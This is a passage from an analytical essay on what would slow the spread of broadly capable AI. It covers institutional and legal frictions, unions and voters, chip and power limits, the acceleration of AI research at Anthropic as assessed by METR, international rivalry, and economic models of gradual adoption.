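Hammond's argument about institutions is more relevant to frictions. At 30% annual growth, an economy doubles in about two years and eight months. A data centre that waited seven years for a grid connection would get it in an economy about six times as large as when it applied. Hammond doubts that today's institutions could survive growth anywhere near that fast. He concludes that Erdil and Besiroglu are implicitly forecasting massive violations of property rights and a change of institutions.

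He may be right, but that does not show that the institutions would keep slowing the spread of AI. Governments can shorten a planning procedure or override a landowner, and some have done so in wartime. Growth models cannot show whether governments would do this for AI, because the models do not include voters or courts.

### Why others expect change to take decades

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that change would be slow even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. One reason is that some knowledge comes only from experiments on people, such as drug trials or changes in economic policy, and societies limit how fast anyone may run them. They compare driverless cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in hours by playing against itself. The cars also learned from experience, but took more than two decades because each stage had to be safe enough before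 a larger one could begin.

They also expect people to move to new tasks as AI makes the old ones cheap, so the work covered by "almost any job" would keep changing. But the essay covers only AI that is far more advanced than today's and still under human control, which leaves out the hardest case. They say they do not know what comes after that, and they consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent.

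The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) argues in *AI is not a normal technology* that the only fundamental disagreement left is whether AI will be able to do everything a person can do, but better. On this view, no jobs will remain if it can, and some will if it can't. This argument leaves out the law. The US rule that a physician must interpret every mammogram would still apply the day after broadly capable AI arrived.

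Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but they think the pace of that transformation will depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in AI itself. They disagree both with people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and with people who want to keep existing institutions as they are. They give resistance to self-driving cars as one example of harmful friction.

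AI may find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether regulators could redesign the trials, for instance by testing more in computer simulations. Broadly capable AI could help with the redesign, so the pace of institutional change is not fixed. Some delay would remain, because a trial that has to show whether patients survive for five years takes at least five years.

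### Would firms still be slow to change?

AI that could do almost any job would weaken the friction from slow organisations more than the other three. AI agents could already do some of the reorganising, and more capable AI could do the rest. It would also have to repeat less of the learning, because a company can train one AI system and copy it as often as its chips allow, as Erdil and Besiroglu note. A hotel chain could teach one AI manager why its bookings go wrong and have copies of it working in 500 hotels the next day.

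If an established firm refuses to change, a firm run by AI could take its customers. Suppose AI-run firms start with 1% of a market, and their sales double every year relative to everyone else's. They would have half the market in under seven years, even if none of the older firms adopted AI. That growth rate is ambitious for businesses that need buildings, permits or a reputation, but not for software companies.

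Company law would still require some human directors. Delaware, where most of America's largest companies are registered, allows only natural persons to serve on boards. One person could sit on the boards of many AI-run firms, so the rule would hardly slow them unless courts held that person responsible for whatever the firms did.

### Strikes and votes

Suppose a port loses €1 million a day when its crane operators strike, because no cargo can move without them. It loses the same amount whether people or machines do the rest of the port's work. But once machines can also run the cranes, a strike costs the port almost nothing.

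A union's power can therefore stay high, or even grow, until machines can do the last essential task, and then collapse. Unions that want lasting protection have to win it while employers still need their members. A contract protects them for only a few years, whereas a law stays in force until someone repeals it.

Workers who lose their jobs can still vote, whereas few handloom weavers could. The drivers' unions that stopped robotaxi bills did so by lobbying and did not have to strike, so they could have done the same with half their members out of work. Union campaigns depend on members' dues, which shrink as jobs disappear. But broadly capable AI would threaten drivers at the same time as lawyers, doctors and managers, who have money and know how to lobby.

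### Who would vote to restrict AI?

The cost of a ban rises with what the technology can do. New Jersey's ban on self-service petrol costs each resident perhaps $20 a year, while a ban on AI that stopped American output from doubling would cost an average of about $90,000 per person a year.

But few voters are average. If the extra income went to the owners of chips and AI companies, someone about to lose a $50,000 job would be better off with the ban, however large the total. If the government shared a tenth of the extra output equally, that person would receive $9,000 a year and would still prefer the ban. If it shared 60%, the payment would be $54,000, more than the lost salary. The vast gains that Erdil and Besiroglu expect would therefore weaken resistance only if most people could count on a share.

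People may also become more afraid of AI as it becomes more capable, so the most valuable systems could be the ones they most want to ban. For example, a model that can help a hospital find security flaws in its software can also help a criminal find them.

Many Americans already want AI to slow down. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026).

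Neither question asked people what they would give up to slow AI down, and alarm about AI comes and goes. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, counts at least one wave of alarm a year since a 2023 open letter called for a pause in the largest AI experiments. The latest came in September 2026, after a security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, who warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

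That month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal department for it. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) argues that the ban would cover existing systems. Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress.

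The act has not become law, and President Trump could veto it. But even the narrower ban would differ from every restriction on AI described so far, because it would limit what AI can do instead of where people may use it.

### Scarce chips would protect some jobs

Chips would still be scarce when broadly capable AI first appeared. In the central estimate above, one H100 chip supports about ten AI workers, and renting it costs about $24,000 a year. If each AI worker could replace an employee who earns $50,000, the chip would be worth up to $480,000 a year, and firms would bid its rent up towards that level. Even if real systems produce only an eighth of the estimate, as current prices suggest, the chip would be worth $60,000 a year.

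Chip rents that high would keep AI out of low-paid work. Firms would use the chips they could get to replace engineers and surgeons before clerks. For a while, many people would keep jobs that AI could do, even if no law or union protected them.

High rents would also pay for new chip factories. Matching the world's 3.6 billion workers would take about 19 times as many chips as are running now. Reaching that number would take about three years at the growth rate projected for 2027, or more than seven at 50% a year. The chips would need nearly 300 gigawatts, about six and a half times what today's chips use, even if the power needed per unit of computing fell by 30% a year for three years. Electricity would then be a more serious limit than it is now. The wait would be shorter if models became more efficient and longer if tasks did.

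### AI research escapes most of the frictions

Most of these frictions do not slow one important use of current AI, which is research on AI itself. A company that builds a model can start using it the same day without a licence. Its programmers rarely have a union, its records are already digital, and a computer can check much of the work. The main friction left is the supply of chips, which researchers need for experiments.

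The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

To get better evidence, METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (summarised in Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies.

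In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers.

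Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of each researcher. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment. A model's ability depends on both computing power and methods, so if computing grows no faster than before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, then

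progress in methods = √(labour × experiments)

If the number of experiments stays the same, labour has to become four to nine times as productive. Cotra puts the current figure at about ten, because researchers make the easy discoveries first. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve, though workers can misjudge how much AI helps them.

The same formula shows how a limited supply of chips can slow research. To double progress in methods again without running more experiments, a company would have to make its researchers four times as productive as they already are.

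Coding may also no longer be what limits researchers. In a July note, METR (2026) considered what an eightfold rise in code output implies. AI may have made coding at least 23 times as fast, so that researchers now spend their time on other work that code cannot replace. Or AI may have sped coding up by less, but each extra piece of code is worth more. In the first case, AI research has its own weak links, and further progress depends on whether AI can do that other work too.

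Kapoor and colleagues doubt that AI can do open-ended research yet. They had AI agents attempt it in the field of AI, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This is compatible with METR's finding, since much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. AI can make researchers much faster while people still choose the questions.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration, based on what it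 expects from future models rather than what it has observed in current ones.

Some people expect the acceleration to reinforce itself. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that, on a naive extrapolation, AI will fully automate its own improvement in less than a year, but that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear.

AI's abilities are already growing much faster than its use. At its current doubling time, METR's time horizon grows tenfold in a year. At the rate estimated from the Census Bureau's figures, the share of American firms using AI would rise from 25% to about 35% in that time. If AI research speeds up and the other frictions remain, the gap will widen.

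Criminals can use AI without waiting for an organisation to approve it, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A hospital may take months to approve an AI tool that finds flaws in its software, while someone who wants to break in can use a similar tool right away. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore want governments to help schools, hospitals and power grids test their defences, and to improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Obstacles that delay such defences make AI more dangerous, even though they slow its spread.

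### Would rivalry wear the limits down?

Governments that fear falling behind in AI have a reason to remove obstacles to it, but mainly those that affect military power or exports. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever wins superintelligence "wins", as Sinha reports. A country in such a race has a strong reason to build data centres and avoid restricting AI research, but much less reason to let AI renew prescriptions, because no foreign rival gains when Utah's doctors keep that work. Rules that protect local services could therefore last through an intense race in AI research, and the race would widen the gap between what AI can do and what people are allowed to use it for.

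Whether states could agree to slow down depends on what they think winning is worth. Suppose two rivals each get 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If a state that races alone gets 5 and leaves the other with nothing, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. If a state that races alone gets only 2, because AI that escapes control would harm the winner too, each prefers to slow down as long as it trusts the other to do the same. Evidence that AI is dangerous could make an agreement possible, but each side would still have to check that the other was complying.

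Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that verification would work for long. Nuclear weapons are hard to build without enriched uranium, and they say AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck. The main techniques for building AI are widely known, and other states can match the best models within months. A single breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat a limit that relied on its high cost. But their claim about bottlenecks goes too far for now, because only a few companies make advanced chips and memory, and a gigawatt data centre is hard to hide. Erdil and Besiroglu also think governments could enforce limits on the largest training runs for some time.

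Talks between the two leading countries have produced little so far. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. In its account of the meeting, China said that AI should always stay under human control, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

Companies face the same problem, because one that slowed down alone would risk losing customers and staff to its rivals. Anthropic has sped up even though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for slower progress, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only with adequate safeguards, according to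 The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

OpenAI suggested measuring a model's ability by how well it predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Until the companies agree on a measure, none of them can tell whether the others are keeping to a limit.

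### When is slower adoption worth choosing?

Frictions slow the spread of AI whether or not anyone wants them to. Several economists have asked when a government should deliberately slow a technology that will eventually spread anyway.

*Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2022) assumes that workers in a shrinking occupation need time to move to another. In an extreme case, AI could replace 1,000 clerks at once, but only 100 of them can find other work each year. If the firm replaces them all immediately, AI does the clerical work while hundreds of them wait for a job. If it replaces 100 a year, the remaining clerks do that work instead. Total output is the same either way, so replacing them gradually spares the clerks years without pay at almost no loss to society.

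Some displaced workers would find other work quickly, and AI might do their old jobs better, so delaying automation has drawbacks. Lehr and Restrepo weigh these against the harm to workers, and recommend a tax that slows automation and is then gradually phased out. They calculate such taxes for the automation of routine jobs and for competition from Chinese imports. The case for a tax is weaker where a government can compensate workers directly.

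Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, looks at what happens when a retraining system fills up. His model holds the final amount of automation fixed and changes only the speed. The number of displaced workers who find new work each year is

M = Z × (1 − exp(−ρU/Z))

where U is the number of workers waiting or retraining, Z is the most that the system can handle in a year, and ρ is the rate at which people would finish if there were no queue. Suppose Z is 100 and people would normally need a year. With ten people in the system, each needs about a year, and with 500 each needs about five. Some give up and leave the labour force, often for disability benefits or early retirement.

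He compares two speeds of adoption, with a retraining system just large enough for the busiest year of the slower one.

| | Slower adoption | Faster adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Time from 10% to 90% of eventual adoption | 14.6 years | 4.4 years |
| Workforce displaced in the busiest year | 2.6% | 8.7% |
| Displaced workers who leave the labour force for good | 8% | 26% |

These figures imply that AI eventually automates about 35% of tasks. Faster adoption would then put up to 6% more of the workforce permanently out of work. The Census Bureau's figures suggest that adoption would take American firms just under nine years, which is between the two adoption speeds.

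Faster adoption can still be worthwhile because the gains also arrive sooner. In the model, it is worthwhile if full adoption eventually raises output per worker by at least 7.2% after all costs, or 12% if free time after leaving the labour force is given no value. The studies of AI's effects so far found gains of 0.3% to 4%, but the gains from broadly capable AI would surely exceed 12%.

At the peak of the slower path, each extra worker who loses a job costs other people in the queue the equivalent of 1.29 years' average pay. The firm does not bear this cost, so it has little reason to consider the queue and may automate earlier than is good for society. More training places would usually help, though the pattern is irregular. As training capacity shrinks, the gain needed to justify faster adoption rises from 3.4% to 9%, then falls to 7.6% because so many people give up even when adoption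 is slower.

Levy Yeyati assumes that other parts of the economy can absorb workers who retrain, and that automation does not raise wages there. The wage assumption may make fast adoption look more harmful than it is. The assumption about retraining fails if AI can do almost any job, because workers would be retraining for jobs that AI can also do. Slower adoption would still give people time to save, retire or vote for a different way of sharing income, but not to find work that is safe from AI.

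Another argument for adopting AI slowly is that it may be dangerous. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models a new technology that raises growth across many sectors but that people may misuse, with society learning about the risk over time. Suppose AI would add 10 to output in its first year, there is a 10% chance that it causes damage of 200, and everyone will know by the end of the year whether it is dangerous. Using it everywhere immediately has an expected value of 10 − 20 = −10, so society should wait. A sector that would gain 1 and has the same 10% chance of suffering damage of only 5 should start immediately, because its expected value is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

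Acemoglu and Lensman find that adoption should be gradual, usually starting slowly and speeding up later. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt the technology more slowly. Firms adopt too quickly when they do not bear all the damage. In the example, a firm that would bear a fifth of the damage expects a net gain of 10 − 4 = 6 and goes ahead. Applying the same rule to every sector helps, but is generally not enough, because the possible damage differs between sectors.

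The result depends on learning about the danger in time. If people can discover a flaw only by using the technology widely, they learn little by waiting. The result also depends on the damage being large compared with the gains, and people disagree about this most for advanced AI.

Today's limits on the spread of AI match these recommendations poorly. They are strongest where workers have a union or a licence, whether or not AI is dangerous there. In the United States, an AI system that examines eyes had to pass a trial before anyone could sell it, while an AI company can use a new model to help design the next one without any such approval.
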